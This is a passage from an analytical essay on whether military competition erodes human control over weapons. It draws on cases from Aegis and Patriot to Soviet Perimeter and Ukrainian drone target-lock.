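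Rossiter and Layton describe further obstacles to copying. A state may be unable to build the leader's robots, and export controls may keep it from buying them. It may then invest in jamming or cyber attacks that make the robots less useful. But a latecomer can skip the cost of research and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Night-vision goggles gave American soldiers a great advantage until almost everyone had them, including non-state fighters. If delegation is as easy to copy as goggles, whoever delegates first won't keep much of an advantage for long, but human control may still disappear on both sides.

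### Learning the wrong lesson from a victory

To copy a winner, an army also has to know why the winner won. The Chilean army adopted the Germans' spiked helmets along with their staff training. The helmets were harmless, but they show that an army can copy something that contributed nothing to the victory.

Wars between modern armies are rare, which makes the causes of victory hard to identify. Suppose that delegating control of weapons to machines raises an army's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to 60 per cent, which would be a large advantage. An analyst would need about 190 wars to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this advantage by the usual statistical standards, and the two armies in each war would have to be identical except that only one delegated.

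Real opponents differ in many ways at once. In 1991 an American-led coalition beat Iraq with stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and guided weapons, but it also had better-trained troops and more allies. Rossiter and Layton note that people often credit technology for that victory, but that historians find it hard to isolate the decisive cause of any war. Napoleon's army owed its success more to organisation, morale and command than to better equipment, so an enemy who copied only its cannon would have missed the main reasons for that success.

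Soldiers can draw the wrong lesson even from a spectacular result. CNAS's *Future of Warfare* (2015), Paul Scharre's testimony to the US Senate, cites a 1943 memorandum by Lesley McNair, the general in charge of the US Army's ground forces. McNair still considered the German blitzkrieg an aberration and wanted tanks to serve the infantry. Scharre also notes that the British used early machine guns to conquer much of Africa, where their opponents had none. At the Somme in 1916, they attacked Germans who also had machine guns, and 20,000 British soldiers died in a day. Drones that attack without human approval might likewise do very well against an enemy without drones, but the victory would reveal little about a war in which both sides had them.

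A defender of the Darwinian claim can reply that armies learn from engagements as well as from wars. An army may launch two hundred drone attacks in a week, and it can easily compare the hit rates of drones with and without an operator. This reply is strong, but hit rates record the benefits of delegation much better than its harms. An autonomous drone that gets through jamming shows up in the figures the same evening, whereas a mistaken attack that widens the war may happen once in ten years. An army that learns only from frequent events will therefore tend to delegate too much. Human control could then disappear through emulation even if keeping it would have served the army better.

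### The X-47B and the tanker

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental unmanned US Navy jet, landed on the carrier *George H. W. Bush* off the coast of Virginia. Software guided it through one of the most difficult landings in aviation without remote steering, while operators watched. On a later approach that day, the software detected a fault in a navigation computer and the jet diverted to an airfield on land.

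The navy had a programme to follow the experiment with an operational drone for surveillance and strikes. For several years, officials and members of Congress argued about what the drone should do. Some wanted a relatively cheap aircraft that would circle for hours and attack lightly defended targets, while others wanted a stealthy bomber that could get past the air defences of a country such as China. In early 2016 the Pentagon dropped both ideas and asked for a tanker to refuel piloted fighters. Boeing won the contract in 2018 for what is now the MQ-25.

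Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) puts much of the blame on culture. He argues that armed forces readily accept robots for surveillance and supply but resist giving them combat jobs. Pilots, who hold many of the senior posts in naval aviation, are helped by a drone tanker but might be replaced by a drone bomber. Horowitz's theory predicts this resistance. Yet the same navy had paid for the X-47B, and in 2015 its civilian head, Ray Mabus, said that the F-35 should be, and almost certainly would be, the last piloted strike fighter it bought. Robert Work, who had argued for a carrier-based combat drone in 2008, was the Pentagon's second-highest official when it chose the tanker. Cultural resistance alone doesn't explain why he didn't get the bomber.

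Another explanation is a shortage of money, though this doesn't show why the navy gave up the drone in particular. A stealthy drone would have competed for funds with the F-35, which was already late and over budget, at a time when Congress had capped defence spending. The tanker was a less demanding aircraft and was expected to be cheaper. But budgets reflect priorities, and the navy kept paying for piloted fighters.

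The navy also needed tankers. It had retired its older ones, and by its own estimates its F/A-18 fighters used between a fifth and a third of their flights to refuel each other. If a carrier has 44 of these fighters and a quarter of their flights are for refuelling, tanker drones free the equivalent of 11 fighters for combat. They also let all the fighters fly further, so the carrier can stay away from Chinese missiles. The navy could therefore have had good reason to choose the tanker even if its admirals felt no loyalty to pilots.

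Mission need and money seem enough to explain the timing, and culture may have made the choice easier. This case doesn't show how much each mattered, because all three favoured the same aircraft. The navy has since begun design work on combat drones that would accompany piloted fighters, so its resistance wasn't permanent. China's flying-wing drone first flew four months after the X-47B's landing, and China kept developing it as a combat aircraft. If armed drones appear on Chinese carriers, the pressure on the US Navy will increase.

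The X-47B case is only partly about human control over attacks, although it is sometimes told as a story of robots held back by sentimental pilots. The aircraft could land itself, and it never carried weapons. A strike version might have flown itself to the target area and still waited for an officer's approval before attacking. The case shows that a leading navy can demonstrate a new form of autonomy and then decline its most obvious military use for years without suffering a defeat, but not that a navy would keep human approval of attacks if a war were going badly.

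### Pressure from inside the organisation

Institutions can also speed up the move to autonomy. In a chapter of *Robotics and Military Operations*, a collection edited by Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal and published by the US Army War College in 2018, the Canadian scholar Elinor Sloan lists several forces behind it, including competition with adversaries, the speed of war, unreliable radio links, tight budgets and the staff shortages that result from them. The last two would push an army toward autonomy even if it had no rival, and could make human control nominal just to save on staff, as with the two officers approving a thousand strikes a day.

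Manufacturers add to the pressure, since a company that sells autonomy has an incentive to tell a ministry that rival countries are ahead, a claim the ministry may find hard to check. Rossiter and Layton describe how governments in a contest as intense as the Cold War fear that rejecting even an outlandish project might let the other side win. They also mention prestige, which helped drive the space race. A general may want a drone swarm partly because another country has shown one at a parade.

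Scharre also discussed the fear of falling behind in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. She asked whether one country would eventually take people out of the loop, do better and pressure its adversaries to follow. Scharre recalled Work's worry about competitors more willing to delegate, whose machines might make worse but faster decisions. He said armed forces might feel they had to speed up even if they were uncomfortable doing so. He expects such a change to take decades and regards what works on the battlefield as the final test.

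Scharre doubts that there is an arms race in military AI, partly because it accounts for so little of US defence spending, roughly 1 per cent according to the summary published with the interview. He sees instead an "adoption competition" over which organisations can make good use of the technology. He told Rodriguez that in most military revolutions, having the technology first or having the best version mattered less than working out what to do with it.

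If Scharre is right, buying autonomous weapons isn't enough to gain the advantage, and the best way to use AI may keep people in some decisions. He thinks keeping them there would probably be worthwhile even if machines became better at thinking. But the 1 per cent budget figure doesn't mean that the loss of control is small, because removing an approval step can cost almost nothing when it is only a setting in the software. Competition over adoption could also favour the army that reorganises itself most completely around its machines.

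### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Armies can learn from their mistakes without being destroyed and replaced by better ones, which weakens the Darwinian account of them. McNair misread the blitzkrieg in 1943, yet the US Army fought across France with armoured divisions the next year. A force can restore human control over its weapons in the same way, and where the approval step is only a matter of rules, it can do so without waiting for a new model of the weapon.

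Armies can also act before they have results to learn from. In his Senate testimony, Scharre urged the Pentagon to experiment more with new ways of fighting, and suggested "human circuit breakers" as a safeguard against failing autonomous systems, even if they caused some delay. Unlike a mutation, which spreads only if it helps at the time, an army can accept a small daily disadvantage to avoid a rare disaster. Foresight can also lead armies to reduce human control, as in the security dilemma, where each side arms because it fears the other.

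Unlike animal species, states can even agree to change what happens to the loser. For much of the nineteenth century, a country could cease to exist because its army was weak. Governments later agreed to treat conquest as illegitimate, and if Fazal is right, this is one reason so few states now disappear. Governments could in principle make similar agreements about autonomous weapons, and have been discussing them in Geneva.

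Such rules can also fail quickly. Fazal fears that the norm against conquest will wither if governments don't enforce it. Sloan writes that the United States had rejected unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning, for decades but adopted it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The country had lost ships and aircraft, but its survival was not in danger. Its leaders deliberately removed a restraint, whereas natural selection involves no deliberate choice.

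## The record of automated air defence, anti-ship missiles and nuclear forces

If military competition removes human control over weapons, the loss should be greatest where rivalry was longest and most dangerous, which makes the Cold War the best available test. Over four decades, both alliances built weapons that could attack without a person's approval and put them on their warships. The US Navy also fielded a missile that searched for enemy ships by itself, but later withdrew it. Leaders would have had only minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, yet there is no firm evidence that either side ever let a machine alone decide to fire nuclear weapons.

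### Guns that fire without approval

In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, connect the American Phalanx gun with the alarm the sinking caused among navies, which already worried that their defences reacted too slowly. Phalanx entered service around 1980 as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles.

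Phalanx has its own radars and computer. A search radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects, and the computer checks whether each one is fast enough, and heading close enough to the ship, to count as a threat. A second radar tracks the threat while the mount turns the gun towards it. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without waiting for a person's command. The second radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet. Phalanx can't send a signal prompting an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of its way or stop the gun from firing.

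Aegis, which the US Navy first took to sea in 1983, works at much longer range by linking a ship's main radar to its missiles. Officers write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that describe a threat by features such as speed, height and course. An operator can approve each shot, or the crew can choose a mode in which Aegis fires at whatever matches the rules unless someone stops it. In that mode a person is on the loop, and people exercise most of their judgment when they write the rules.

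Navies accepted this because missiles leave so little time to respond. In the earlier timing example an officer had up to 58 seconds to decide, but Phalanx engages missiles only in about the last two kilometres of their flight, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in under seven seconds, so the crew has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire.

Leaving an automated defensive gun off can get sailors killed. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. A year later, in the same waters, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain approved the shot himself. His crew believed that an Iranian fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's own data showed that the aircraft was climbing.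 Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee good judgment when that person expects an attack and has a few minutes to decide.

Automated air defences have spread widely. Bode and Watts cite estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems and that more than 45 have close-in systems on their ships, about 2,000 in all. By 2017, the makers of Phalanx, one such close-in system, had produced over 850 for more than twenty states.

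These figures include owners that may not use automatic mode. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. The US Army has the same rule for C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx. Many armed forces own a gun that can fire by itself, but nobody has published how many use it that way.

Automatic ship guns are the best support that history offers for the inevitability claim. American, Soviet, Chinese and Dutch engineers all built them, and navies that agreed on little else bought them. But these navies were responding to the speed of missiles, not to each other's automation. A navy facing Exocets would want such a gun even if no other navy had one, so the Darwinian account isn't needed to explain the purchase.

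Observers disagree about how much control the navies gave up. Sauer calls these weapons automatic rather than autonomous, because they repeat preprogrammed actions against objects, within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings. He thinks a ban could reasonably exempt those that shoot only at incoming munitions. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, judged in 2020 that Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful human control.

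Bode and Watts reject that judgment. They argue that operators have gone from actively controlling air defences to passively supervising them, and that decades of this practice have led governments to accept a weak kind of control without ever discussing it. The rules still require an operator's approval, but when the machine works at full speed, the operator may have only a moment to refuse, and control then means little.

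Bode and Watts have better evidence about what the weapons can do than about how crews use them. Their *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers 28 systems and relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing. They use response times and the number of targets a system can track at once as proxies for lost control. These measures show how hard it would be for a person to keep up, but not how often anyone tried. Bode and Watts deny that further automation is inevitable, and they want treaty rules requiring that operators understand the system, know the situation and can question the machine's choice of target.

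The good record of some ship defences may not carry over to newer weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out in a 2026 paper that Aegis and Patriot follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace a mistake afterwards. A program that learned from examples may fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings. The group wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. It would exempt time-critical defences, accepting the loss of human control in those defences while trying to prevent it elsewhere.

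### Patriot before 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shows how automated weapons can spread. Eighteen countries operate it, according to CSIS's reference page *Patriot*. Its radar finds a target, a computer classifies it, and a crew in a control station decides what to do. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

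John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for over 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that its engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States had briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in much more crowded airspace. Early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that the computer handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the first units received Patriot in 1984, the Army told them not to use that mode.

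In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for Patriot crews to manage each step, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot and made automatic mode standard. It also cut the crews' training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that these changes would end badly, but the people he showed it to did nothing.

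No one seems to have decided that Patriot should run with little human control. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a retrospective on how the Army had fitted soldiers and system together, Hawley (2007) writes that the change came "by degrees" as engineers added automation to deal with better weapons. This is close to the third version of the inevitability claim, gradual drift. Competition accounts for only some of the steps, though. Crews used automatic mode because of the Scuds, but the Army shortened their training without any enemy forcing it to.

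### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators' screen showed it coming straight at them. The operators sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer but got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

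The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, and it lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command investigated and concluded that the crew had acted within the rules.

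A person in the loop approved this attack, and the British inquiry's list of eight contributory factors shows why that didn't prevent the mistake. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world when it should have covered only those Iraq might fire, and the Tornado's descent matched it. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

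Commanders now tried to restore a human step by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but keeping its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that they were in automatic mode. A Patriot missile launched, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

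An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that Central Command decided against disciplinary action. There had been an extra human step, but the man who took it didn't understand what it would do.

Patriot had meanwhile done its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, and almost certainly destroyed every one. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on two of them, or about one in 20,000. Yet those two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the American units' 11 engagements. When nearly everything in the sky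 is friendly, a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong in a large share of its attacks.

Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and because they seldom do the work themselves, they are out of practice when it goes wrong. Operators of automated systems therefore need more training than their predecessors, but the Army had given them less. American air defence rules had long required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules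 require human control.

### What changed after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley considered Patriot out of the fight from then on. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

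The Army made smaller changes. It added oversight of decisions to fire, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught operators to question the computer's output. The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator involvement, with new software and displays to support it. But the Army did not substantially lengthen its training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Tests of new Patriot software continued to produce mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

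The Air Force's order shows that an armed force can take back control from a machine within days, in the middle of a war. This counts against the idea that each step towards delegation is permanent. By then, however, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire at the areas Patriot protected, so the slower procedure never let one through. Hawley himself thinks that an attack by large numbers of missiles would require nearly autonomous operation, because people trying to approve each shot would be overwhelmed. A stronger enemy might well have forced the Air Force to withdraw its order.

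### A missile that searched for ships

Ship and air defences respond to attacks. Weapons that search for their targets are a further step towards autonomy, and they have a long history at sea. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, calls Germany's Second World War Wren torpedo, which homed in on sound, in effect the first autonomously guided munition. But a submarine captain normally fired it at ships he had already found. The anti-ship version of the American Tomahawk missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, had to do more of the searching itself.

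The US Navy wanted to hit Soviet warships beyond the horizon, up to about 460 kilometres away. A crew would launch the missile towards the expected position of a Soviet ship, where it would fly a search pattern and attack when its sensors found a suitable ship. Nobody would approve the final choice of target or be able to call the missile back.

At roughly 880 kilometres an hour, the flight took 31 minutes. A warship steaming at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres when the missile arrived. If the report of its position was already an hour old at launch, the circle grew to about 22,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Wales. The missile might detect the Soviet ship there, or it might detect a freighter, a neutral warship or nothing.

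The Navy never fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat, and in the early 1990s it withdrew the missile and converted the stock to other versions. It had at least three reasons. The Soviet fleet the missile was built to fight was no longer much of a threat. The Gulf War had just created demand for land-attack Tomahawks. And without fresh information about where enemy ships were, a captain risked hitting the wrong ship or wasting an expensive missile that took up one of his few launch tubes. It's hard to say how much each reason mattered, but no treaty or public campaign forced the withdrawal.

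The Navy fielded the missile, a working autonomous weapon, at the height of the rivalry with Moscow and gave it up voluntarily only when that rivalry had ended. Its withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence against the inevitability claim than it first appears. Then, as China built a large fleet, the United States bought the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which, as Sauer notes, can select its target by itself in the last phase of flight. This sequence fits the second version of the claim rather well, because delegation rose and fell with the threat. But the doubts about the earlier missile's targeting also matter, because the Navy would have had a better reason to keep some in storage against the next rival if they had reliably found the right ships.

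### Why Harpy found buyers

Bode and Watts cite writers who call Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone a "second-wave" autonomous weapon, with close-in ship defences as the first wave. Israel sold the Harpy to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The United States objected in the mid-2000s to Israeli work on China's Harpies because it was worried about Chinese military power near Taiwan, not because the drone attacked without human approval.

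Harpy spread and the anti-ship Tomahawk didn't, though both had buyers with dangerous enemies, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference. Harpy's task of finding air defence radars was much easier than the Tomahawk's task of finding warships. A radar reveals its position when it transmits, and its signal differs from those of most civilian equipment. A warship among merchant ships may be hard to identify, particularly if its own radar is off.

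A failed attack is also a smaller loss to the user with Harpy than with Tomahawk. If a Tomahawk finds no ship, the navy has wasted the missile. If enemy soldiers turn their radar off because a Harpy is overhead, the air force has got much of what it wanted, since its aircraft can then fly past the air defence battery. A mistake may still be terrible for other people, as in Sharkey's example of a radar on a school roof, but those people have no say in whether the military buys the weapon.

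Harpy's maker later introduced a related drone, Harop, which armed forces also bought. It carries a camera and a radio link so that an operator can choose the target and break off an attack. A radar-homing drone is no use against a command post or truck that isn't transmitting, but an operator with a camera can recognise both. In this case, human control let the drone attack more kinds of target, so competition gave buyers a reason to want it. The advantage lasts only while the link works, and an enemy may be able to jam it.

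### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Scharre's *Army of None* notes that Moscow was already on alert for retaliation because the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier.

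The duty officer at the warning centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and he knew that Oko was new and had faults. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had misled the satellites.

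Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Senior officers and political leaders would still have had to act on his report, and they might have waited for radar confirmation, so the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. But his case does show that a person can make a difference even with minutes to decide and a computer reporting an attack. The Patriot crew, in much the same position, had learned to trust their system and fired. Petrov distrusted his, and he had a reason to doubt the alarm that did not depend on the machine. The Patriot crew were short of radio equipment and had almost nothing else to go on.

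American warning systems failed in similar ways. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed what appeared to be a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. For an automatic launch system connected to those computers to make the same checks, engineers would have had to program them in advance, anticipating false alarms from causes such as training tapes and sunlit clouds.

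### What Perimeter does

The Soviet Union probably came closest to automating the decision to fire when it put the Perimeter system into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles based in West Germany could kill them within ten minutes, before they had ordered retaliation. Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible even then. Its central parts are command rockets that fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. In a test in November 1984, a signal from a command rocket launched a missile from another site.

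Public accounts of who or what launches the command rockets are less certain, because they rest on interviews, memoirs and a few official remarks. The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him. In their version, leaders had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If there had been explosions and the system could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch the command rockets passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

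Hoffman writes that Soviet designers also considered a version without human operators and that the leadership rejected it. But at least one former senior officer told an American interviewer in the 1990s that the launch would be automatic. No published document settles the disagreement. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but how it works today is unknown outside Russia.

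If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, though the officers' control might be nominal. They would be underground, cut off from everyone, with instruments indicating that their country had been destroyed. Yarynich argued that the system made war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait when an alarm was doubtful. On that argument, automating one part of the system gave people more time to decide whether to launch.

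### American launch procedures

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack. Officers compare warnings from satellites with those from ground radars and call him if the threat looks real. He talks to his advisers, chooses among prepared options and identifies himself with a code. The military then sends an encrypted order to the forces. In each launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers check that the order is authentic and turn their keys together.

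Those officers aren't technically necessary. Engineers could have connected the president's order or the radars directly to the missiles. The United States chose to have people at several points in the process, which also protects it against a rogue officer.

Military competition has reduced the time a US president has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A land-based missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that. After allowing for detection, checking and sending the order, common estimates leave the president about six minutes to decide if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before enemy warheads hit them. He still controls the decision, but only weakly, because he has so little time and depends entirely on others for information.

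### The Biden–Xi statement

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar declaration in 2022, but no Chinese leader had agreed to such a statement with an American president before.

In 2026 it is still a political statement. It is not legally binding, includes no inspections and did not involve Russia. It also sets no limit on what machines may do before the decision, such as filtering warnings or recommending a response. A president who approves whatever a computer proposes within six minutes would arguably comply. Both leaders promised something their armed forces had strong reasons to do anyway, so the statement is weak evidence that governments will accept limits that put them at a disadvantage. It does give each side a public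 standard to hold the other to.

### Whether nuclear weapons are a special case

People who expect human control to disappear can reply that the nuclear record doesn't show what will happen with drones or missile defence, because a single nuclear mistake could destroy the country that made it. In the earlier worked game, this means that delegating nuclear launch decisions would harm a state so much that it keeps human control whatever its rival does.

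The reply is largely right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that competition inevitably removes human control. The nuclear rivalry was about as competitive as any in history, and both sides could have automated the decision to fire. The Soviet leadership apparently looked at a design for doing so. This leaves only the narrower claim that competition removes human control where mistakes are tolerable.

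Even the conditional claim is incomplete, because a nuclear state that waited too long might have lost its leaders and its missiles in one strike. The disastrous consequences of a mistake therefore can't explain the restraint by themselves. It also mattered that nuclear states found ways to make waiting less dangerous, above all by hiding missiles in submarines.

A country whose submarines would survive an attack can let an officer such as Petrov check an alarm against radar before it decides whether to launch. Suppose the harm of launching on a false alarm is 100, and let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. If waiting during a real attack would destroy a country's whole ability to retaliate, and it counts that loss as 100 too, launching at once is better whenever *p* is above 50 per cent. If its submarines would survive and it counts the loss from waiting as only 10, launching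 at once is better only when *p* is above 91 per cent.

A ship under missile attack is in nearly the opposite position to a nuclear force. If its crew wait, they may lose the ship, while a wrong shot destroys one aircraft at worst. An army flying cheap drones against an enemy who jams its radio links may be even further from the nuclear case, because waiting means losing the target and much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. Nuclear restraint therefore gives little reason to expect that army to keep human control over its drones.

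Nuclear forces have other protections for human control that ordinary weapons can lack. They have so few weapons that finding people to approve each attack is never a problem, whereas an army planning a thousand strikes a day has to pay for every officer who approves them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no commander has seen figures showing that automatic ones hit more often. Political leaders also strongly want to keep these weapons out of the hands of their own generals, for reasons unrelated to the enemy.

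This restraint may not last, because it depends partly on the submarines. If new sensors made them easy to find, a government could no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack, and the time an officer spent doubting an alarm would again look dangerous.

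## Reports from Ukraine, Gaza and Libya

The Cold War record doesn't show what happens to human control in a long conventional war, where an army can try a new weapon one month and change it the next. Reports from recent wars offer some evidence, but they are less reliable than the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns, whose investigators could question soldiers on their own side. Companies that sell guidance software benefit from reporting high hit rates, and their customers often repeat the figures. Armies keep quiet about what works, and a wreck seldom shows who approved the attack. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that a drone whose pilot chose the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chose for itself. Only the software differs, and Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs so that Russia can't copy it.

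The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether military competition inevitably removes human control over weapons. Russia and Ukraine have fought a full-scale war since 2022, both can build autonomous drones, and jamming gives both a reason to use them. If competition removes human control quickly, humans should already be choosing fewer of the targets there.

### Jamming and target lock

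The most common attack drone on the Ukrainian front is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot watches live video from its camera and steers by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's commands.

Drone pilots tend to lose control in the last seconds of an attack, when they need it most, because the drone is then close to any jammer guarding the target and may lose its line of sight to the pilot. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 2,500 times as strong. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable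 Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. The link can also fail without jamming, when a descending drone drops behind a hill or a building.

Onboard guidance can steer a drone to its target even if the radio link fails. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot flies the drone to the target area by radio. If interference starts on the way, he can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone. Near the target, he searches the video image, identifies what he sees and locks on to it. The software then tracks that point and steers towards it without further commands. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinner.

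The pilot chooses the target and decides whether to attack, and the machine only completes the flight, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says humans still play a significant role in all the systems now in service, above all in choosing the target.

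The pilot gives up the chance to change his mind. If the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and he locks on from 500 metres, it hits about 18 seconds later. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, he can't turn the drone away because the link is gone, although a gunner can't recall an artillery shell either.

However, the interval between lock-on and impact is growing. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has risen from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two in the best conditions. At the same speed, a pilot who locks on at those distances commits to the strike 11, 36 and 72 seconds before impact. He also sees a distant target less clearly, especially through the cheap analogue cameras that many drones carry, and may mark a tractor as a tank. Pilots could therefore make much worse decisions even though they still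 choose the targets.

This looks like the gradual drift in the third version of the inevitability claim, except that some of the people involved have said what they are working towards. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a target-lock module, described to CSIS a five-step plan that starts with target lock and leads to drones that take off, find a target, bomb it and return in radio silence. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they wanted as much autonomy as would help them, with humans deciding only whether to attack. The officers had considered where the steps would lead, and at that time they meant to stop before the last one.

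### How much the guidance helps

The best-known figures come from the same CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

Those percentages come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from trials. Several interviewees agreed on them, but a Ukrainian official had already predicted hit rates of around 80 per cent for AI-guided drones in July 2024, according to the Christian Science Monitor. The prediction may have been accurate, or the interviewees may have repeated a familiar number. The same official put the hit rate without AI at 30 to 50 per cent for most units, and as low as 10 per cent only for new pilots. The gain over a skilled pilot is therefore much smaller. The Fourth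 Law claims that its module raises hit rates two to five times, which can't be true for a pilot who already hits half the time.

The advantage is probably still real. Even a rise in the hit rate from 30 to 60 per cent would halve the number of flights per hit, and so halve the time pilots are exposed to an enemy hunting them. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex says he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. But better guidance does not help a drone that the enemy shoots down. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, Ukrainian officers told RUSI, a British defence institute, that only about 10 per cent of long-range drones reach well-defended targets in Russia.

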